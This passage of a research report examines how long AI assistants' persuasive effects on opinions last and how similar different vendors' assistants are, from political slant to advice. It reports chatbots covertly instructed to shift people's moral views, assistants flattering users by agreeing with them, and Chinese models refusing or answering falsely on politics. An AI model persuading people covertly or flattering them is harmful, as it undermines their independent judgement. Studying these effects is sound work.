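Even a faded trait can have a large total effect if enough people use the models that inherit it. If a model moves each user 1 point towards "yes" on some question, a distant successor that moves each user only 0.2 points has the same total effect if it has five times as many users.

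When a company loses its users to rivals, much less of its models' influence is likely to survive than when it replaces its own model. Rivals' models may keep some of the sentence patterns if they trained on its models' answers, and open-weight models can continue under new owners. But there is little evidence so far that a closed model's hidden preferences persist strongly in models that started from different weights. The churn argument's assumption that successors inherit little is therefore hasty within one company, but closer to the truth when a different company takes over.

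## How long an assistant's effect on a person lasts

The churn argument assumes that an assistant's influence on a person fades once she stops using it. Suppose assistant A moved a woman 3 points towards "yes" on a referendum before she switched to assistant B. If that effect fades within weeks, A's vendor loses its influence on her opinion soon after she switches, but if it lasts for years, it could continue even after the vendor has closed.

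An assistant's effect on a person's opinion can have consequences that outlast it. If someone votes a week after reading an assistant's summary, the vote still counts even if their opinion drifts back a month later. An effect that brief can therefore decide a referendum held next week, even if it fades too soon to matter in one held next year.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on persuasion. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, have them talk to an AI that argues for it, and ask them again immediately afterwards and weeks or months later. They usually also question a control group that had no such conversation, to separate the AI's effect from influences on both groups, such as events in the news.

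### Up to ten months after a conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had a much longer follow-up than earlier studies, which stopped after one or two months. In three experiments, participants had a written conversation about one of ten UK policy positions with either an AI or a person who tried to persuade them. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. They instructed the AI models, which included versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to argue by providing information. The human persuaders ranged from paid survey-takers to champion debaters and professional fundraisers. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

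In September 2026 the researchers invited all 4,055 participants back, and 2,782 rated their views again. The gap ranged from 5 to 10 months, with a median of 10.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI models' lasting effect was about 14% of its original size, which was small but probably real. The human persuaders' lasting effect was about 5% of its original size, too small to tell apart from zero. Theories of persuasion gave some reason to expect the AI effect to fade faster, because long messages that arrive almost instantly leave people little chance to think of objections, and opinions formed with less thought tend to fade sooner.

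This is the best evidence on what remains after many months, because the study was large and assigned people to persuaders at random. The estimate is still very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 3% to 26% of the AI effect surviving. Nearly a third of participants didn't return, although return rates were similar for AI and human persuaders. The follow-up was not preregistered, and some participants had discussed the same issue in more than one experiment, which may have refreshed the effect.

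A fourth experiment, with 2,888 people, measured behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers still had a detectable effect. The AI's lead over the fundraisers had shrunk from 14.7 pence to 1.4, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so a small lasting effect is possible, but not one near the original size.

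### One month after a conversation

In the first of three experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), some of the 29,560 British participants talked with GPT-4o, which argued for a political position using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting evidence. After a month, 36% of the persuasive effect remained for conversations about ten selected issues, and 42% for conversations about a much wider set.

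Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report a fall from 8.8 to 3.2 points on the ten issues and from 9.0 to 3.8 points on the wider set. Each estimate comes from thousands of participants, and the two agree closely, so they are strong evidence about the first month.

The experiment also included people who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o on one of the ten issues. The message moved them 6.1 points at first, and half of that effect, 3.0 points, remained a month later. Conversation initially moved people almost 3 points more than the message did, but nearly all of that advantage was gone after a month. People may have retained the argument itself more than the experience of discussing it.

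Views of presidential candidates seem to fade at least as fast. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. More than 2,300 people took part, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Harris voters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards him, and Trump voters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her.

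More than a month later, 84% of participants answered again, and Lin and colleagues estimated how much of the change remained in two ways. One compared people who had heard the case for Harris with those who had heard the case for Trump, and found that 26% of the original effect remained, though this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The other checked whether the people who had changed most on the day were still the furthest from their starting point, and found a clear result, with 34% remaining. If everyone who didn't return had gone back completely to their old view, the figure would be 25%.

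The individual method is better at detecting small effects. In simulations where some of the effect lasted, it found a significant result 85% of the time, compared with 41% for the group comparison. But it counts any lasting change, even if the person reconsidered the candidates for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's arguments.

The results for voting intentions show that comparing the groups can be unreliable when effects are this small. On the day of the conversations, people who had heard the case for Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had heard the case for Trump. At follow-up the gap was 3.0 points. The equivalent gap for Trump fell from 2.2 points to almost nothing. It is hard to see why the same conversations would affect intentions to vote for Harris for so much longer than intentions to vote for Trump, so chance probably explains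 much of the difference.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that conversations with an AI reduced polarization by 20 percentage points in an experiment with a representative American sample, and that the effects lasted a month.

### Two studies that found no fading

Some effects look as strong after two weeks as on the first day. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a reflective conversation with an AI could increase intellectual humility, roughly a person's readiness to accept that they may be wrong. Among 400 participants, the gain over a control group was 0.187 on the study's scale both right after the conversation and 14 days later.

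This is only weak evidence that the effect lasts, because two weeks is a short time and the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval includes losses of up to 0.091, almost half of the gain. If humility faded as fast as the British participants' political attitudes, between 33% and 38% of the gain would be gone after two weeks, a loss within that interval.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect that grew over time. The final sample of 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral they found certain acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of these cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating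 was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below.

The study by Teng and colleagues is some evidence that the shift lasted two weeks, but very little evidence that it grew. Forty-seven participants returned after 14 to 16 days. An index of how far people had moved in the chatbot's direction rose from 0.087 straight after the conversation to 0.158 at follow-up. The index for the cases people had discussed with the other chatbot also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030. Subtracting the second index from the first leaves an increase from 0.107 to 0.128, or about a fifth. When Teng and colleagues compared the ratings themselves, the difference between the first day and the follow-up was not statistically significant in either direction.

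Another problem is that high ratings can fall and low ratings can rise without any persuasion, because someone who gives an unusually high or low rating one day will often give a more moderate one later. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. Even so, their study of 47 people is weaker evidence than the British experiments, which had thousands. The chatbot also slightly changed how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, but on the same kind of index that change had disappeared after two weeks.

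### Why one rate of decay doesn't fit

If an effect lost the same proportion every month, each study would give the same monthly retention, meaning the share that survives from one month to the next. When a share R of an effect remains after t months, the implied monthly retention is

r = R^(1/t).

For the AI effect that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured, R is 0.14 and t is about 10, so r is 0.14^(1/10), or 0.82.

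| Study | People | Time since conversation | Share remaining | Implied monthly retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI persuaders | 2,782 at follow-up, all groups | Median 10 months | 14% | 82% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, conversations | Thousands | 1 month | 36% and 42% | 36% and 42% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, written message | Thousands, all groups | 1 month | 50% | 50% |
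| Lin and colleagues, candidate preference | Over 2,300, of whom 84% returned | Just over 1 month | 26% to 34% | About 26% to 34% |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | 400 | 14 days | 102% | 104% |
| Teng and colleagues, after subtracting the control | 47 at follow-up | 14 to 16 days | 120% | 144% |

The figures above 100% reflect noisy measurements taken a short time apart, and converting a two-week change into a monthly rate exaggerates the noise. They can't be steady rates, because an effect can't keep growing by 44% a month on a nine-point scale.

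The mismatch between the two large British studies is harder to dismiss. If 42% of an effect remained each month, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.002 points after ten months, but the researchers found 1.9. If 82% remained each month, GPT-4o's effect of 8.8 points would still have been 7.2 after one month, but it was 3.2. Even the bottom of the confidence interval for the ten-month result, 0.4 points, implies that 71% remained each month.

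The studies would be consistent if most of an effect disappeared quickly and the rest faded slowly. If 40% is left after the first month and 14% after the tenth, monthly retention over the nine months between averages (0.14 / 0.40)^(1/9), or about 89%. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines two experiments, and neither measured the same people at both one month and ten.

The averages also don't show whose views stayed changed. A remaining effect of 1.9 points could mean that everyone kept a small part of the change, or that about one person in seven kept all of it and the others went back to their old view.

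The studies differ in other ways that could affect how fast people change back. The AI models in the 2026 experiments all used information to persuade people, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation when message length was unlimited. GPT-4o used that approach in only some of the 2025 conversations. If people remember facts longer than stories or appeals to their values, the effect would fade more slowly in the newer study, even in the first month.

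How long the effect lasts probably also depends on the subject. Americans in the autumn of 2024 heard about Trump and Harris every day, so other messages soon competed with what a chatbot had told them. Hardly anyone hears arguments about a fictional manager's nephew outside the study, and participants who see the same case again after two weeks may remember their earlier rating.

### From one conversation to years of use

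All of these follow-ups measure how much effect remains from one conversation, or at most a few, in which an AI was trying to persuade someone. According to both British studies, few people would choose to have such long, dense conversations about politics outside a paid survey. The woman who used assistant A for a year had hundreds of exchanges with it, mostly about other things, and nobody had told A to change her mind. Each exchange probably affected her opinions much less than a 14-minute argument would, but the exchanges continued throughout the year.

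A simple calculation suggests how repetition could matter. Suppose each month of using A pushes her 1 point towards "yes", that 40% of each push is left after a month, and that 90% of the remainder survives each month after that. The total effect after many months of use approaches

1 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9² + … = 1 + 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 points.

If she then stops using A, 2.4 points are left after six months, or 47% of the total. Only 24% of a single 1-point push would be left after the same time. The effect of long use fades more slowly because most of it comes from older pushes that have already lost their short-lived part. If influence works like this, single-conversation experiments underestimate how long a regular user stays influenced after leaving.

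The calculation makes the doubtful assumption that the hundredth attempt to persuade someone works as well as the first. People who already agree can't be persuaded much further. In the 2025 British experiments, the most persuasive combinations of model and method shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average, but by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A regular user might also tire of an argument, or might come to trust the assistant more and accept its claims more readily. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen an effect.

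*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data on repeated conversations, though over only four weeks. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults had one conversation a week about climate change, mathematics anxiety or health misinformation. Each person kept the same topic and model (GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek or Mistral). Before each session, participants rated their trust in language models. Afterwards, they reported how far the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they held their original view. Researchers can follow trust and self-reported persuasion from week to week, and can use the full conversations in the dataset to check whether people's wording moved towards that of their model.

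The design can't show how long repeated influence lasts. Every participant talked with a model every week, so there is no comparison group without conversations. The final ratings came straight after the fourth session, before any effect had time to fade. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 770 finished, and they may have been unusually interested or patient. The models had instructions to point out fallacies and never let the user change the subject, so the conversations differed from how people normally use an assistant.

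The persuasion experiments also do not measure how long people keep an assistant's phrases in their own writing, or keep relying on an assistant for advice. Finding out would take a study that randomly assigned regular users to keep their assistant, switch to another or stop using assistants, then followed their opinions, writing and habits for a year or more. The effects on opinions, writing and habits might last for different lengths of time. After switching, a user's opinion about a referendum can fade because she rarely thinks about it, but she may still ask an assistant before anyone else because she practises that habit every day with the new assistant.

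## How alike assistants from different vendors are

The churn argument holds only if assistants differ in what they tell people, and the layer argument holds only if they are alike, so much of the dispute depends on how similar they are.

### Answers to open-ended requests

The best-known evidence comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, such as requests for slogans or story ideas. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 language models, putting each request to each model 50 times. They compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity score is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

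Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some models even used the same phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote when asked to describe a range of phone cases. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

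Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that almost any two sensible answers to the same question look similar when the baseline is answers to unrelated questions. As a fairer baseline, they measured the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level the original paper treated as a sign of convergence. An average of 0.71 between two vendors' models could therefore simply mean that both answered the question.

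Some of the effect remained when measured against the new baseline. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. This is better evidence that a model repeats itself than that models from different vendors give similar answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the metaphors about time, using answers from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90% of the answers, while weaving, one of many rare images, appeared in only 3%. They note that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and that nobody had measured how often people would do so when given the same request. They tried to measure this in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the submitted answers came from AI.

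### One-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) counted exact matches between models' answers instead of using embeddings, which are hard to interpret. It gave 105 models from more than twenty companies 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of replies to the tree prompt. For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

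Parikh scores each model by its surprisal, a measure of how unexpected its answers are given what all the other models said. If the other models gave N answers in a category, k of them the same as this one, and V is the number of different answers that anyone gave, the answer's surprisal in bits is

−log₂((k + 1) / (N + V)).

The added 1 keeps an answer that no other model gave from having an infinite score.

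Suppose the other models gave 100 answers, of which 95 were oak, 4 maple and 1 willow. The eight answers from the model being scored are six oaks, one maple and one baobab. The two sets of answers include four different trees, so N + V is 104. Each oak scores −log₂(96/104), or 0.12 bits. The maple scores 4.38 bits and the baobab 6.70. The eight scores average 1.47 bits. A model that answered oak every time would score 0.10.

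The real averages ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. Models from the leading American companies averaged 1.54 bits and those from Chinese companies 1.59, so a model's country of origin made little difference on these prompts. The unusual answers came mostly from small or lightly trained models that few people use as their assistant.

Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies but 36% of people's. Only 31% of people thought of an oak first when listing trees. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004, listing as many examples as they could, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. One of the two exceptions was countries, where 66% of the students named their own.

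Models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree on the next one. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. Asking for something unusual doesn't add much variety, since models asked for an unusual fruit named durian 44% of the time.

A model's vendor has some effect on its answers. For 56 of the 93 models with relatives in the census, the model with the most similar rare answers was a relative, compared with about 43 expected if relatives had no particular words in common. Still, Parikh concludes that consulting three assistants is in effect sampling nearly the same source three times.

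### Asking again or switching models

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) includes the human comparison that *Artificial Hivemind* lacked. The researchers gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 open-weight models, 50 times each, and compared the models' answers with those volunteers had written to the same prompts.

| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
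|---|---|
| The same model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Switching models therefore gives a user more variety than asking the same model again. The gap in variety between asking the same model again and asking a second person is 0.200, and switching models closes 0.107 of it, or slightly over half. Different models were more alike than different people in every language except Basque.

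The study used only open-weight models, so it left out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the volunteers'. Davey and colleagues checked that length didn't explain the repetition within a model, but they didn't report the same check for pairs of different models.

### From similar wording to similar influence

None of these studies measured an effect on readers. Two essays about a referendum can have the same structure, tone and vocabulary but recommend opposite votes, and an embedding model may still rate them as similar because they share a topic. Essays with no phrases in common might both leave the reader leaning towards "yes".

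Similar wording matters most for influence on users' language. If every assistant uses the same stock phrases, a user will pick them up whichever assistant she chooses. For influence on opinions and decisions, it is more useful to compare the positions assistants take and the advice they give. Even this comparison is incomplete, because two assistants that take the same position may differ in how persuasive they are or how much people trust them.

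### Political positions

Shortly before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had six models write speeches, letters, opinion pieces and other texts about 107 policy proposals (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). Another model rated each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely in favour).

When requests didn't specify a side, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions. Each differed from the other five models by about a quarter of a point on average. OpenAI's model was more cautious and wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the proposals, while no other model did so on more than 43.

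Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, differed most on migration, crime and gender.

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |

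A Swede who switched from Claude to Grok would probably get a text arguing the opposite side on a third legal gender. On burqas and deportation, she would get stronger versions of positions that the other models also tended to support.

On gender, the other five models on average supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the existing reform, a combination few Swedish voters would support. The models probably tended to argue for whatever proposal the request contained. All the vendors' models share this tendency, but it doesn't push everyone the same way, because people ask about different proposals.

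The user's instructions mattered more than the choice of vendor. When a request called a proposal a bad idea, at least 97% of each model's texts argued against it. A vendor's slant therefore matters most for users who haven't made up their minds. Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking the ratings against human judgement, and they tested the models through a programming interface rather than the vendors' apps, which might behave differently.

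Tests that cover American politics had similar results. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-played scenarios and scored them from −100, most conservative, to +100, most liberal. Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok scored −8, but its answers varied so much that the result was not statistically different from zero. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which used politicians' social media posts from several countries, found that most models favoured posts by Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans. In Russia, they mostly favoured the opposition.

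Researchers disagree about how much Grok differs from other assistants. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that puts it among the left-leaning majority and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight. The PsyPost article *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes a study in which Grok's answers to ten polarising statements matched those of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. xAI has changed Grok repeatedly, so these studies may have tested quite different versions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) argues that the kind of test matters too. A model can agree with a liberal statement in a questionnaire and still write a balanced essay about it.

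### Broader values

There is less evidence on values beyond party politics, and it is more mixed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* makes models choose between pairs of people, companies and countries, for example by asking whose growing influence they would welcome more. Parikh describes the resulting rankings as nearly identical across models.

Tunguz reports a values test that found wide differences between models. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 scored almost the same, while a later DeepSeek model was at the opposite end from R1 on a scale from traditional to secular values. If that is right, a vendor's own update can sometimes change an assistant's values more than switching to a rival would. However, this is a second-hand account on an investor's blog, and the other evidence mostly points to consistency within a vendor.

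*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked at dilemmas in which two values conflict and models disagree strongly. Models from the same vendor generally favoured similar values. All the Claude models, for example, emphasised ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. Models from different vendors evidently differ, but the paper can't show how often these differences come up in ordinary use, because it selected dilemmas on which models disagree.

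### Personal advice

Assistants seem most alike when people bring them personal problems. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) compared three models with human commenters on 1,280 situations described on Reddit. Some human replies comforted the person, while others challenged them or offered practical help. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the role of a reassuring healer in 91% to nearly 100% of replies, compared with 46% for the humans. A language model classified the replies, and using a different one changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

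Models can also give similar advice after classifying a situation differently. In *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), four models sorted 11,565 posts about relationships into 70 categories, and all four chose the same category for only 17.8% of the posts. Yet the models consistently held back from recommending that the person leave. On posts where all four identified harm, their score for advising the person to leave was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the most popular Reddit comments. The models' score was 0.28 on posts where none identified harm.

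Reddit commenters aren't a standard of good advice and may be too quick to tell strangers to end a relationship. But if assistants are too slow to do so, someone with an abusive partner might get the same soothing reply from every vendor's assistant. A second assistant would then seem to confirm the first one's advice.

### Chinese models on Chinese politics

The clearest differences between vendors concern China. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while GPT-4o never refused. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 60% for the four Chinese models and from 0% to 2.8% for the others. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist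 who had worked on nuclear weapons.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, kept requests the same except for the country. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the request was about China than when it was about a foreign or fictional place, so general caution doesn't explain the refusals. The models were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing opinions, even when the planned event was peaceful and supported the government.

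Differences this large are unusual. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) asked 19 models for help with 50 accurate claims that are critical of China. Ten of them complied less often than on other political topics, but by less than ten points. Claude Opus 5 was more willing to help with these claims than with harmless ones. A person who switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek may notice no difference when asking about a sore knee, though she will notice a large one when asking about Tiananmen Square.

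### Shared data, similar training and copying

Vendors collect much of their training text from the same public web, so anyone who publishes enough text there can affect many vendors' models at once. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a public training dataset for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

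To see the effect of such text, they trained a small open-weight model further on it. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Messing, one of the researchers, later tested nine newer commercial models. All of them answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable in both languages.

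Part of the slant on this subject is therefore shared across vendors, and part is specific to the vendor. A Chinese speaker who switches from DeepSeek to Claude avoids some of the slant, but she might avoid more by asking Claude her questions in English.

Vendors also train their models in similar ways after this first stage. Parikh traced the effect in open models whose makers had published a copy after each stage of training. Even before any training as an assistant, these models gave the highest probability to the most popular answer in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on examples of good replies. In the largest model, it raised the share of answers that matched the most popular one from 23% to 54%. Part of that rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all. Later stages added little. The favourite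 answers seem to come from the web, and fine-tuning makes models give them much more consistently. Distillation, covered earlier, can make different vendors' models even more alike.

This convergence isn't inevitable. DeepSeek made two of the models in the census from the same base, and they scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have become more conventional over successive releases, but several of the newest Claude models have become less conventional.

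### The comparison with network television

Vendors also have a commercial reason to be alike, since most want the same enormous audience. Matthews's *Pro-social media* compares this with American television news from the 1950s to the 1990s. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing the news on one of three networks. With so few competitors, a network had little to gain by being different, and all three kept to a narrow range of official sources and respectable opinions.

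Peter Steiner gave the standard economic explanation in 1952, in a model of radio. Suppose 78 out of 100 viewers will watch only light entertainment and the other 22 only documentaries. Channels that show the same kind of programme split its audience equally, and each channel wants as many viewers as possible. With three channels, all of them show light entertainment, because a third of 78 is 26, which is more than 22. A fourth channel would get only 19.5 viewers by joining them, so it shows documentaries. A single company that owned three channels would put documentaries on one of them, because a second light entertainment channel would bring it no new viewers. Competition between a few companies can therefore produce less variety than a monopoly.

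By this reasoning, a few large vendors will all aim for the middle of the market, and a newcomer will do better by serving people they neglect. Grok's branding fits that newcomer role. People's stated tastes also pull vendors towards the middle. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which people preferred more neutral answers and saw many models' answers as left-leaning.

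Matthews's main example is Grok. After a US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether she had tried to run him over. Grok said she hadn't, which annoyed many conservative readers. Matthews says Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. He thinks such agreement could give people a more widely shared view of the facts, after years of social media dividing them.

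A shared view can still be unfair or wrong. Matthews notes that in 1961 CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation. A few years later, Smith could say the same things on television without trouble.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a network showed all its viewers the same programme, while an assistant writes a new answer for each person. The economic model assumes that a channel must choose which viewers to please, but an assistant may not have to choose among its users.

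### Brands, national rules and flattery

Some vendors try to make their assistants distinctive. According to *Differentiation and personality in AI models*, from Asimov's Addendum, OpenAI set the pattern of a careful, accommodating assistant, Anthropic built its brand on values and character, and Musk created Grok in opposition to both. When early tests placed Grok to the left of centre, Musk said that xAI would move it, and the Swedish results suggest that its position has changed on some subjects. But assistants with distinct personalities can still give very similar content, and the essay acknowledges that the three largely agree on facts.

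Government rules also make assistants from different vendors less alike. Since 2023, China has required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens national unity. Companies must register a service before they launch it, and 611 had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Such rules may change answers only on subjects a government cares about. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) argues that American values persist in Chinese models. Other countries that pay for national models to protect their culture may have the same problem if those models are trained on the same web data.

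Personalization can lead the same assistant to answer two users differently. The *Asimov's Addendum* essay reports that instructions its writer saved for Claude, so that colleagues could repeat his work, worked better with his own history than with anyone else's. After a year of use, an assistant's answers may depend more on what it has stored about the user than on which company made it.

Flattery can persist when users switch assistants without moving the population in any one direction. Suppose every assistant tends to agree with its user. A woman who leans towards "yes" on the referendum will hear good arguments for "yes" from A and again after she moves to B, while her neighbour, who leans towards "no", will hear good arguments for "no" from both. Flattery would thus defeat the churn argument without supporting the layer argument's claim of a common push. It is also Matthews's main source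 of doubt about his prediction. He suspects that extreme cases affect only a minority of users after very long conversations, but says that he doesn't know.

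## Whether influence adds up across all vendors

Assistants are alike on some subjects and different on others, so when users switch, part of the influence on a population changes and part stays the same. The following formula, which is this report's own illustration and not a published model, adds up the parts.

P = u × (c + Σ sᵢdᵢ)

P is the average push on some question across everyone in a population, including non-users. The share of people who use any assistant is u, and c is the shared component of the assistants' push. For each vendor i, sᵢ is its share of all use and dᵢ is its vendor-specific component. Σ sums over all vendors. The formula restates the sum given at the start, where the shared component was written as s.

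Switching vendors changes only the shares inside the sum. When people start or stop using assistants altogether, u changes, and the total rises or falls with it.

### What ChatGPT's lost share would change

By Similarweb's estimate, ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026. Suppose that everyone uses an assistant, so that u is 1, and that d is +0.5 for ChatGPT and −0.5 for every other assistant. The vendor-specific part of the push was then

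0.718 × 0.5 − 0.282 × 0.5 = 0.218

in October 2025, and

0.564 × 0.5 − 0.436 × 0.5 = 0.064

in September 2026. How much difference this makes depends on c. If c is 1, ChatGPT pushes its users by 1.5 and its rivals push theirs by 0.5 in the same direction, so the total falls by only 13%. If c is 0, ChatGPT and its rivals push in opposite directions, and the total falls by 71%.

| Shared component c | Total, October 2025 | Total, September 2026 | Change | Growth in u that would offset it |
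|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.218 | 1.064 | −13% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 0.468 | 0.314 | −33% | 49% |
| 0 | 0.218 | 0.064 | −71% | 241% |
| −0.1 | 0.118 | −0.036 | Reverses direction | None |

In the last row, the shared component points slightly away from ChatGPT's own slant. ChatGPT's share was large enough in October 2025 for its slant to outweigh the shared component, but by September the total had changed direction.

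The churn argument is therefore strong on questions where c is close to zero and weak where c is large. The same population could be in the first row for relationship advice and in the third row for questions about a third legal gender. The totals cover only new pushes. Public opinion still includes the effects of older ones, so it would change more slowly than the table suggests.

### Growth in the number of users

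The number of people using assistants has grown while ChatGPT's share has fallen. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which 49% said they use chatbots, including about a quarter who do so every day. The figure in 2024 was 33%, according to *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), so u grew by 48%.

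The older survey asked people whether they had ever used a chatbot, while the newer one asked whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and lost interest would probably say yes to the older question and no to the newer one, so the real growth may have been larger.

If c is 1, user growth of 48% would raise the total by about 30% despite ChatGPT's lost share. If c is 0.25, the total would barely change, and if c is 0, it would still fall by more than half. These comparisons are rough because the growth in users and the fall in ChatGPT's share cover different periods. But if c is 0, growth in the number of American users could not now restore the total, because that would take 3.4 times as many users and about half of adults already use chatbots.

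Weekly use has grown quickly in most countries but not in the United States. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) describes surveys of about 2,000 people in each of six countries. The share who had used generative AI in the past week, averaged across the six countries, rose from 18% to 34% in a year. In the United States it rose from 31% to 36%. This 16% growth is barely more than the 14% needed to offset ChatGPT's lost share when c is 1.

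*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% of American non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, 16% somewhat likely, and 5% very or extremely likely. If everyone who was at least somewhat likely to start did so, and nobody stopped, about 60% of American adults would use chatbots.

The share of people an assistant can influence also depends on the subject. Only 13% of the Americans surveyed get news from chatbots. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% across the countries it covers, but only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. Press Gazette reports that the weekly figure stayed at 6% in the United States. For a referendum, u may be closer to these figures than to 49%, although people can ask an assistant how to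 vote without thinking of it as getting news.

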